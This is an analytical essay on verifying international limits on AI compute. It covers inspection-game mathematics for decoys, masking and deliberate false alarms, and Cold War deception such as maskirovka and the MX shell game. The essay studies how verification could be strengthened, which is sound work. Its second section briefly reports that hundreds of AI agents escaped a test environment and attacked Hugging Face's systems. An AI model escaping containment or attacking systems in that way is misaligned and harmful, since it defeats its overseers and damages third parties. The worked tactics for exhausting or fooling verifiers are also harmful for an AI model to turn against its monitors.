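# Decoys and False Signals in the Verification of Limits on AI Development

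## Limits on AI development and the signals used to check them

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) takes this definition from United Nations bodies and applies it to artificial intelligence. The verifier is the rival government, international agency or hired auditor that does the checking. The operator, called the "prover" in technical papers, is the party under inspection, which owns or runs the computer chips. An operator that breaks an agreement has good reason to interfere with what the verifier sees. It can set out dummy equipment, disguise one activity as another, forge records, or arrange to pass a test. Weapons inspectors dealt with such tricks for decades before anyone proposed a limit on AI.

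### The debate over slowing AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if the need arose (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the field "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He asked companies to admit outside evaluators and to work with government on safety standards. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, thought these steps alone would not slow development much. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from the autumn, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI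 was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (for xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact named for the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The document states no consequences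 for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In December, the six companies added deadlines, promising to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

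The accord is a weak basis for verification because it sets no ceiling on what the companies may build and lets each operator choose its own auditor. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders. That change would matter most if a company were trying to deceive, since an auditor who depends on the operator for access and payment is poorly placed to pursue suspicions.

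Governments have made more progress on talks about AI than on limits to its development. In September, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The planned work included sharing testing methods and opening a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps caps AI development in either country.

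Others want a cap, or something close to it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September meeting that the two countries should use it to start to gain time for methods of controlling AI to catch up. The most confident proposal about checking is in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which would put inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, with the right to question staff and examine hardware. It likens sneaking an unapproved training run past them to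 getting a plane off a runway unseen by air traffic control. The comparison is fair if the controllers know about the runway and nobody has tampered with the radar, but an operator set on cheating would try to undermine both conditions.

The quality of the checking also determines how much permitted work an agreement would disrupt. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on for permitted work.

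### Compute, and why limits are written in it

AI software is hard to see. Mittelsteadt, writing about military machines such as drones, observed that algorithms "run invisibly, leaving no obvious visible markers", so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program controls a given function. The commitment on military decisions that Bessent described would be hard to verify for this reason. Building the most powerful models is easier to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which occupy buildings and use a great deal of electricity.

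Many proposed limits concern compute, the amount of calculation that a piece of work uses. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. The same chips can do both, so an operator with a cap on training but not on inference could disguise training as inference.

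A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. In November 2025, for example, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them would reach the threshold in about twelve days at top speed, or in roughly a month at 40 per cent of top speed, a more realistic rate for training.

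*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A lower threshold catches more of what worries its supporters, but the verifier then has to find smaller uses of chips in less time. The paper also cautions that proof of compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit is safe. Even if a verifier can show beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, someone still has to work out whether that number keeps people safe.

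### Four things a verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four goals. Two concern work that the operator has declared, and two concern work that it has not.

| What the verifier must establish | Main signal | How an operator might falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reported its declared work truthfully | Recomputation of a sample of the work | A forged training record |
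| The declared work obeys the rules | Tests of the declared model, and checks of its data and code | A model that behaves well only under test |
| Declared sites do no hidden work | Power draw, network traffic and telemetry, set against the declared total | A training run that resembles inference |
| No large undeclared sites exist | Satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers | A data centre inside an ordinary-looking building |

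Suppose a company under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP declares one training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP at one data centre. The run may have used twice that much, or the figure may be accurate but the model may fail a safety test that the agreement also requires. The company may have reported that run honestly while using chips in the next hall for another, or it may own a second data centre that no outsider knows about. Ruling out one of these possibilities does little to rule out the others. For example, a perfect power meter at the declared data centre would not detect computing at a site five hundred kilometres away.

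A declared site is a facility that the operator has reported and opened to some form of checking. Recomputation means running a sample of the declared work again, on machines the verifier trusts, to see whether the results match. It works best with a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of a record that the operator hands over at the time of the work. The fingerprint does not reveal the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint, so the operator cannot alter it undetected after learning which part the verifier will examine. Telemetry is data a machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature or memory use. For undeclared sites, the verifier relies on national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help.

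To reach the four goals, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be largely independent of the others and, in its full form, able to verify compliance alone. Independence matters because an operator that has learned to fool a power meter can still be exposed by an engineer who talks. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many accomplices the operator has and how loyal they are. The chip features, taps and sensors are less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get round them until research on them has made substantial progress.

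### Decoys, masking and deliberate false alarms

Mittelsteadt uses "spoofing" for any method of deceiving a verifier in order to pursue forbidden AI work. In practice, this means feeding a false signal to a sensor, a record or a test, and an operator can use the false signal for three purposes.

A decoy is a fake object, site or activity that resembles the one being monitored. It can use up inspectors' time or inflate a count. It can also stand in for a real item that has been moved elsewhere, as dummy AI servers did in 2025.

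Masking makes a real forbidden activity look like a permitted one, or like nothing at all. Examples include a training run with the power pattern of inference and a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above.

In a deliberate false alarm, the operator triggers warnings with activity that the agreement allows. The operator may have nothing to hide at the time, but it benefits later, once the verifier has used up its inspections, lost credibility through mistaken accusations, or raised its threshold for reacting.

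The remedies conflict with one another. Close examination usually exposes a decoy, since a dummy has to be cheaper than the real thing and so must lack something. Masking is harder to counter because it gives the verifier no reason to look closely. The natural response is to investigate fainter signs, but a verifier that investigates every faint sign is the easiest to exhaust with false alarms. Forged data can serve as a decoy, mask real activity or raise false alarms. For example, an invented log of harmless work can fill the hours in which a forbidden run took place, and an odd but innocent reading can bring inspectors to the wrong building.

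### Misses, false alarms and detection in time

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A miss is a violation that raises no warning. A false alarm is a warning raised by permitted activity, whether or not the operator provoked it. With any given sensor, the verifier can reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because both depend on the warning threshold.

Compute accounting shows the difficulty. At a declared site, the verifier estimates the total calculation the chips performed and subtracts the work the operator declared. A site with 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, roughly ten times the work of the thousand-chip run described above. If the verifier's estimate is uncertain by 10 per cent, an entire forbidden run of that size fits within the uncertainty. The verifier could treat smaller gaps as suspicious, but idle chips, failed jobs and imprecise meters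 routinely produce them. If it checks 100 sites every week and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will face about 52 false alarms a year, each of which may lead to an inspection and anger the operator.

Repeating a check helps less than it seems to. If a sensor has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation each week, and the weeks are independent, it has a 94 per cent chance of catching it within eight weeks. But if the operator finds a way to deceive the sensor in the first week and uses the same method in the other seven, the chance stays close to zero. A different kind of evidence therefore adds more than another reading from the same instrument. A refusal to cooperate can also count as evidence. As Baker and colleagues point out, an agreement can define refusal as a violation in its own right, and verifiers in nuclear non-proliferation can already presume that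 it indicates a substantive breach.

The best-known standard for adequate verification comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator and former Deputy Secretary of Defense, whom Mittelsteadt quotes. If the other side breaks a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the verifier should detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Under this standard, small violations may go undetected, and so may large ones for a while, provided that the verifier finds them in time to respond. Negotiators have fought over what counts as adequate, most bitterly in the talks on banning nuclear tests.

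For AI, the hardest part of the standard to meet is acting in time. A state that secretly builds a few missiles has to build many more before they change much, which gives the verifier time to respond. A training run produces a file of weights that the operator can copy and move in minutes. After that, the verifier may be able to prove the violation but not take away the benefit. For a thousand-chip run at the 10²⁴ threshold, the verifier would have about a month to notice the run, rule out innocent explanations and persuade someone to act.

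Mittelsteadt accepts that an operator with enough will and resources could get around any mechanism, but he does not think this makes verification pointless. Verification should catch spoofing in time to act, and where it cannot guarantee that, it can still discourage cheating by leaving the operator unsure whether it will be caught. Deterring cheating is easier than detecting it reliably, but it works only if getting caught has consequences. Under the White House accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board and no penalty follows, so a company tempted to cheat would have little to fear from the audit beyond embarrassment.

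## Inspection games: what a decoy costs the inspector

A verifier that cannot search everywhere has to sample, and decoys make the sample less likely to include the real thing. Game theorists began serious work on the problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of it, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). Their models, known as inspection games, pit a verifier with limited resources against an operator that may gain by cheating. Each side chooses its best strategy knowing that the other is doing the same.

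### Sampling from a diluted population

Suppose an operator has N sites that look alike from outside and hides a violation at one of them. A verifier that visits n sites at random finds the violation with probability n/N, so ten visits among 100 sites give a 10 per cent chance. If K of the sites hide violations, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that every visit lands on an innocent site, which statisticians calculate from the hypergeometric distribution. With K = 1 the formula reduces to n/N.

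If the operator adds 100 decoys that inspectors can distinguish from the real sites only by visiting them, the odds fall by about half.

| Ten visits per round | 100 sites | 200 sites, half of them decoys |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, one round | 10% | 5% |
| Five violations, one round | 42% | 23% |
| One violation, seven rounds | 52% | 30% |
| One violation, fourteen rounds | 77% | 51% |

A verifier can recover the chance of detection it loses to decoys by repeating its inspections. If it draws a fresh random sample each time, its chance after r rounds is 1 − (1 − n/N)^r. Fourteen rounds among 200 sites are then about as good as seven among 100, but they take 140 visits instead of 70. The violation also has to last through all the rounds. The thousand-chip training run described earlier takes about a month, so an operator facing monthly rounds would run the 5 per cent risk of detection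 only once. A verifier can improve on these figures by removing each exposed decoy from its list, as long as the operator cannot build new ones or move real work into a site that inspectors have already cleared.

### When a decoy pays

If a verifier visits n of N sites per round and the operator adds one decoy, the verifier needs an average of n/N extra visits per round to keep its chance of detection the same. If a visit costs V and the decoy lasts for R rounds, cancelling it costs the verifier R × (n/N) × V. A decoy that costs less than this forces the verifier to spend more than the operator. With visits at $100,000 each, one site in ten visited per round and a decoy that lasts for two years of monthly rounds, the break-even price is $240,000. A fake data centre with working power and cooling would cost far more, so the verifier could cancel it for less than the operator spent. A fake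 entry in a computing log costs almost nothing, so the verifier has to make faking more expensive instead of relying on more sampling.

An operator that is cheating may buy decoys even when it would lose the spending contest, if it expects the verifier not to respond. Each additional decoy cuts the chance of detection by n / (N × (N + 1)), or about 0.1 percentage points for the first decoy in the example. If avoiding detection is worth $1 billion to the operator, the first decoy is worth about $1 million and the hundredth about $250,000. Each decoy is worth more when the verifier visits more sites, because n is in the numerator.

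Environmental regulators have met the same problem. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, describes "sanitised areas", parts of a factory that exist only to give inspectors something clean to look at. In his model, concealment and compliance are competing investments. Heavier fines and more frequent inspections raise the return on both, so the firm may spend more on hiding and, in some conditions, pollute more. More thorough inspections avoid this, because he assumes they make concealment less effective. Pollution rises only if each extra dollar of concealment cuts the chance of detection by a larger proportion than the last. With simple dummies, the hundredth cuts it by a smaller proportion than the first, so more frequent inspections still help. Inspections close enough to recognise a dummy also make the decoys themselves less effective.

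Decoys do the most damage to a verifier that does not expect them, as *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) finds in a model of military scouting. If the opponent expects decoys, a player that always sent false signals would give itself away, so in the extreme case its best policy is to send true and false signals equally often. Real verifiers also have to guess how many decoys the other side can deploy. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models a game in which an adversary hides illegal items across many locations and neither side is sure of the other's resources.

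The cost of inspection can determine whether an agreement is possible at all. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. The pause can hold only while each country gains at least as much from it as it spends on the monitoring needed to discourage cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, that condition holds for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts for an actual treaty, but they show that decoys can wreck an agreement without hiding anything if they make checking expensive enough.

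### Inspections spread over time

A verifier must also decide when to look. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, that a cheater might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their samples. He then set out a game that later theorists have extended many times. The game lasts n periods. The verifier can inspect in m of them, and the operator can violate the agreement in at most one. The operator sees each inspection as it happens, so it knows how many remain. An inspection finds a violation if and only if both happen in the same period. The operator's payoff is −1 if it is caught, +1 if it violates and escapes detection, and 0 if it complies throughout. The verifier's payoffs are the reverse.

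The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. A predictable verifier loses it, because the operator simply violates in the other period. These are the operator's payoffs from its choice in the first period:

| | Operator violates now | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects now | −1 | +1 |
| Verifier waits | +1 | 0 |

If the operator waits while the verifier uses up its inspection, the operator can violate safely in the second period for a payoff of +1. If both wait, the verifier will inspect in the second period, so the operator complies and gets 0.

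Let p be the probability that the verifier inspects in the first period. Violating at once gives the operator an average payoff of −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p, and waiting gives it p. The verifier minimizes the better of these two payoffs by making them equal, at p = 1/3. The game is then worth 1/3 to the operator. By the same reasoning, the operator violates in the first period with probability 1/3. With these strategies, the operator gets away with a violation four times in nine, gets caught once in nine, and complies in both periods four times in nine.

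For any n and m, the value to the operator is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Dresher solved this version, and the mathematician Michael Maschler solved it for any payoff from complying that lies between the payoffs for escape and capture, according to Ferguson and Melolidakis in *On the Inspection Game*. Over twelve monthly periods, the game is worth 0.85 to the operator if the verifier has one inspection, 0.55 if it has three and 0.18 if it has six. A larger penalty also lowers the operator's value. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) gives a formula that allows for different penalties. With three inspections in twelve months, the value falls to 0.05 if the penalty for getting caught is ten instead of one. He also proves that the verifier does not need to know whether the operator has already cheated in a period without an inspection. The same inspection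 probabilities remain best however many violations the operator plans, provided that the penalty grows in proportion to the prize.

The periods in Dresher's game can be ambiguous events instead of months, such as earth tremors under a nuclear test ban, any of which might be an explosion. An operator that can create extra events can raise n. With three inspections, going from 12 events to 24 raises the game's value to the operator from 0.55 to 0.76, and the verifier needs six inspections to bring it back to 0.53. Decoys spread over time therefore burden the verifier about as much as decoys spread over a map.

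### Announcing a random schedule

So far, whatever one side loses the other gains. In practice a verifier also loses when it catches a violation, because the agreement has failed to prevent one. If the verifier loses 1/2 when it catches a violation and 1 when it misses one, then in the two-period game the operator violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the verifier's expected loss is also 2/3.

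Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that the verifier can announce in advance the probabilities it will use to choose when to inspect. The operator lacks this option, because once it has promised to comply it can hardly announce that it will break its word. Suppose the verifier commits to inspecting in the first period with a probability just above 1/3. Violating at once is then slightly worse for the operator than waiting, so it waits. The verifier inspects about as often as before, but its expected loss falls to 1/3. Von Stengel shows that, in general, the right announced probabilities lead the operator to comply for as long as any inspections remain.

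The remaining loss of 1/3 arises when the verifier uses its only inspection in the first period and the operator cheats freely in the second. A verifier should therefore avoid letting the operator know that no inspections remain. One remedy von Stengel raises is for the treaty to specify an overall inspection rate and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of visits.

The commitment also has to be credible. Once the operator is complying, the verifier would rather skip the visit, and an operator that foresees this will not comply. The verifier can therefore use a randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, to choose when to inspect, with odds that both sides can check. However, *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, notes that in real security settings it is hard to tell whether the other side can observe a strategy before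 acting. A random plan also does not help if inspectors are easy to spot. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections on public transport covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Imperfect checks and rare violations

In Dresher's model, inspections never fail. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test, in which the verifier must judge from uncertain data whether the operator has broken the rules. The operator decides whether there is a violation to find, taking the quality of the test into account, whereas in an ordinary test nature determines whether there is anything to find.

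Avenhaus works through a simple version in which an operator gains G from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one. The operator complies when the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + L). If the gain equals the penalty, the check has to catch more than half of violations. If the gain is ten times the penalty, it has to catch more than about 91 per cent.

False alarms complicate this because each one harms both sides. Suppose the verifier can decide whether to check. If the operator always complied, checks would produce only false alarms, so the verifier would stop checking and the operator would start to cheat. The operator therefore violates some of the time, and by Avenhaus's formula it does so more often as false alarms become more common. For example, suppose the verifier loses 1 from a missed violation, 0.5 from a detected one and 0.1 from a false alarm, and a check misses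 30 per cent of violations. The operator then violates about 1.4 per cent of the time if the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and 5.4 per cent of the time if it is 20 per cent.

The verifier can again solve this problem with an announcement. It always checks, and it publicly commits to a false-alarm rate, which also determines how many violations the test will miss. Avenhaus shows that the operator complies if this rate is at or above a critical value and violates if it is lower, so a verifier that cannot tolerate false alarms cannot deter violations.

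Tolerating them is hard, because when violations are rare most alarms are false. Take again 100 sites that a verifier checks weekly, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, and suppose that five of the year's 5,200 checks coincide with a violation. If the sensor catches 80 per cent of violations, it raises four true alarms and about 52 false ones, so only 7 per cent of alarms are real. In general the real share is

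πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

where π is the proportion of checks that coincide with a violation, d the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate. Here π is about one in a thousand, so α dominates the result. Lowering α to 0.1 per cent would make 43 per cent of alarms real. (These rates are invented, though experiments in 2026 measured real ones for chip telemetry.) Sending every alarm to a second, equally good and independent check would raise the share to about 86 per cent. But if an unusual and permitted job sets off both checks, the second adds nothing.

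### Why an operator may want harmless alarms

An operator can exploit these odds by deliberately causing false alarms. Suppose the verifier in the example can investigate 80 alarms a year, which is enough for the usual 56. If the operator runs 50 unusual but legal jobs that each trigger an alarm, the total rises to 106, and 26 alarms are investigated late or not at all. When a training run lasts only a month, a late investigation may be little better than none.

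The extra alarms also make real violations easier to deny. Fewer than 4 per cent of alarms now come from violations, and the operator has a long record of innocent explanations that turned out to be true. When a violation does set off an alarm, the operator can plausibly blame another faulty cooling system. An official who wants to accuse the operator has to persuade colleagues who remember the last fifty cases.

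A decoy's most lasting effect is on the verifier's threshold for reacting. After enough wasted investigations, the verifier will probably raise it. The lower false-alarm rate will look like an improvement, but if it is below Avenhaus's critical level, the operator does better by cheating.

The damage a false alarm does depends on what follows it. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) study a verifier that makes one inspection without the operator's knowledge and a thorough check at the end of the period. The inspection can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. After a false alarm the operator violates at once, because it knows that the verifier has no more inspections until the end. Even so, false alarms add much less than missed violations to the time a violation goes undetected. With a perfect inspection, the operator can expect a violation to go undetected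 for about 37 per cent of the period. A 30 per cent miss rate raises that to 50 per cent, and adding a 30 per cent false-alarm rate raises it only to 51 per cent. A single accidental alarm therefore does little harm in this model. An operator using decoys depends on repeated false alarms and on the verifier learning the wrong lesson from them.

Decoys are also risky for the operator. Each alarm is a reason for inspectors to visit, which is dangerous if there is anything to find, and a site that sets off ten times as many alarms as its neighbours gives the verifier grounds to ask why. The operator gains most when each investigation is shallow and closes without consequences.

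### Covert adversaries and the attribution problem

Decoys and false alarms can lower the odds of detection but seldom bring them to zero, so it matters how high the odds have to be. Cryptographers faced a similar question about computations that distrustful parties carry out together. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) considers a party that will cheat if it can but does not want to get caught, such as a company or government that would be badly embarrassed. This assumption falls between trusting everyone to follow the rules and defending against a cheater who is not deterred by the risk of getting caught. A protocol is adequate if it catches any attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, ε, called the deterrence factor. In one of the paper's protocols, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted calculation and the other opens one at random, which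 gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10.

Deterrence requires the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, to exceed the gain from cheating, where the loss includes forfeiting that gain. *Calling out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, gives the exact threshold as ε > G / (G + L) in the notation used above, the same condition that Avenhaus reached from arms control. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the break-even chance of detection is 10 per cent, which ten visits among 100 sites provide. If decoys lower that chance to 5 per cent, the break-even penalty rises to 19 times the gain.

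In a simple inspection game, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations, a result theorists call the paradox of penalties. The verifier inspects only often enough to leave the operator indifferent between complying and violating, so a heavier penalty lets it inspect less. The violation rate does not change because it depends on the verifier's payoffs. In laboratory experiments, according to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. A verifier that commits to an inspection rate in advance avoids the paradox.

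A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, applies the covert-adversary argument to AI agreements between rival states. It proposes layering several means of detection, on the reasoning that an operator trying to stay hidden would have to evade every one of them every time. This somewhat overstates the verifier's advantage because, as the draft acknowledges, an operator can practise in secret on a copy of the system and use only the methods that work.

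A deeper weakness of the argument is that it assumes detection leads to blame. Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to report cheating only when a party has really cheated, so their verifier has no false alarms. Monitoring equipment does not guarantee this. A record may fail to match because of a violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case, and the mismatch does not show which. If the system catches 90 per cent of violations but only one warning in ten leads to consequences, a violator's chance of facing consequences is 9 per cent, below the 10 per cent needed to break even on deterrence in the example. Treating every mismatch as a violation would be no better, because false accusations would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

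A verifier that is certain of a violation may still be unable to convince anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi point out that in the original scheme the victim could have forged the evidence, so an outsider has no reason to believe the accusation. In their solution, the parties sign their messages so that a detected cheat leaves a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an innocent party. They also had to stop a cheater from walking away once it saw which part the other side would examine. A cruder solution to that problem is to count refusal as a violation. Signed evidence suits computing records, where an operator has committed itself to a file and then cannot produce it. It is much less useful for a strange power meter reading, because the reading proves only that the power draw was strange.

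For ambiguous cases, the draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. Tests before the agreement takes effect would show which false alarms are common and what causes them. Under the draft, an operator that cannot produce the data behind a fingerprint it handed over fails the check outright. If it produces the data but a rerun gives a different result, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a false declaration or faulty equipment.

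The operator might first explain the anomaly and repeat the job, then open its logs for the surrounding hours, and finally admit inspectors to the hall to examine machines and question staff. These escalating steps would weaken the harmless-alarm tactic, because the operator would give up some secrecy with every alarm it provoked. They would also give the verifier a motive to invent alarms in order to see more. The draft describes a related abuse, in which the verifier's equipment triggers faults on purpose to leak information, and suggests an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the verifier would come under suspicion. A similar limit could apply to alarms at the operator's sites.

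The draft does not specify what an investigation would involve, which it calls partly a political question. Both sides would have to accept the final step before either knew which of them would face it first. They would also have to go through the steps quickly. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years, because computing power keeps growing. A six-month investigation started at that point would finish too late to stop the trailing country from catching up.

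## Fake missiles and fake warheads in Cold War arms control

The Soviet Union had a name, *maskirovka*, for the tactics that inspection games describe in the abstract. It covered camouflage, dummy installations, feints, secrecy and false information, from a platoon hiding its vehicles to a government misleading another about its plans. Soviet officers taught it as a branch of military science, and nuclear weapons gave them a strong reason to apply it to missile bases. A Soviet military writer, in a text on camouflage that the CIA (1962) released, argued that no installation could survive modern weapons once the enemy knew its coordinates, so missile units had to hide from aerial reconnaissance.

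Good evidence about particular dummy sites in the Soviet Union is scarce. An unsigned history blog, Weapons and Warfare, describes fake factories and arms dumps on the routes of American spy planes. It also says that after shooting down an American U-2 in May 1960, the Soviet Union built dummy anti-aircraft missile sites to deter further flights. The evidence is better for North Vietnam, whose forces the Soviet Union armed and later trained in deception. On 27 July 1965 American aircraft attacked two anti-aircraft missile sites there and lost six planes. The pilots had to act before anyone could take a closer look, and photographs taken after the raid showed that one site held a dummy missile and the other was empty.

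In Cuba in 1962, Soviet intelligence used the reverse of a decoy by leaking true reports through a discredited source. Cuban exiles had been sending false reports of hidden missiles for years, and American analysts had stopped believing them. When Soviet agents passed accurate details of the real missiles through the same exile groups, the analysts dismissed those too. U-2 photographs revealed the missiles that October.

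President Reagan wrote in a 1983 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that maskirovka had enjoyed "previously unsuspected success". Analysts made many of the discoveries behind this judgement only after re-examining intelligence gathered over many years. An archive of old images therefore helps a verifier, because comparing them with later evidence may expose a deception that worked at the time. But a discovery that takes years would fail Nitze's test of detection in time to respond.

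### The SALT rules on concealment

The Soviet Union would not admit American inspectors, so early agreements on nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other national technical means. In 1972, in the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Article XV of the 1979 SALT II treaty repeated both promises. It also prohibited withholding telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight), for example by encrypting it, when doing so would impede verification.

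These rules still allowed maskirovka for forces that SALT did not limit, such as tanks. But a verifier that saw a cover over a missile silo no longer had to show what lay beneath it, since the cover could itself be a violation. The rules' weakness was that the words "deliberate" and "impede" left room to argue that a roof was there to keep off the snow.

SALT also counted launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites can photograph silos but not missiles stored in a warehouse. This discouraged decoys, since a dummy silo that looked real in satellite images might count against its owner's limit.

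### The MX shell game

The United States soon had to reconcile a deception of its own with these rules. Its land-based missiles stood in fixed silos, which Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy. On 7 September 1979, President Carter announced a "shell game" for the new MX missile (Medalia 1981, *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program*). The missiles would move among a much larger number of shelters, so an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the shelters to be sure of destroying the missiles.

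*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, describes the Air Force's plan to place 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters, about a mile apart, in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, with decoys in the other 22, for a total of 4,400 decoys. A large truck would carry missiles and decoys between the garage-like shelters.

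The Office assumed that a Soviet warhead aimed at a shelter would destroy it 85 per cent of the time, and it wanted 100 missiles to survive an attack. With one missile for every 23 shelters, about 2,300 shelters had to survive. If the Soviet Union aimed W warheads at the system, the United States therefore needed

2,300 + 0.85 × W

shelters. The Office's figures follow this formula closely. The costs are in 1980 dollars and include ten years of operation.

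| Soviet warheads aimed at the system | Shelters needed | MX missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

The original plan was adequate only for the number of warheads in the top row. Against 7,000 warheads, 4,600 shelters would have saved about 17 of 200 missiles. Offsetting the 4,300 additional warheads in the second row would have cost another $18.9 billion, or about $4.4 million per warhead. The Soviet Union could have outbuilt the system if it could add accurate warheads for less than that. The Office thought it might be able to do so by dividing the payload of its existing large missiles among more, smaller warheads. The United States would also have had to choose the size of the system years before it knew how many warheads it would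 face.

#### Hiding the location

The Air Force called its central task "preservation of location uncertainty". The decoys had to match a 192,000-pound missile, and the Office listed ten kinds of physical evidence that could tell them apart. A missile shakes and tilts the ground, gives off heat, noise and chemical vapours, emits radiation from its warheads, disturbs the local magnetic and gravitational fields, and changes how a truck carrying it sways round a corner. Some of these signals fade quickly with distance. A magnetic disturbance is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles, so how good the decoys had to be depended partly on how close the public could come. The Carter administration had decided to fence only the 2.5 acres around each shelter and leave the surrounding land open.

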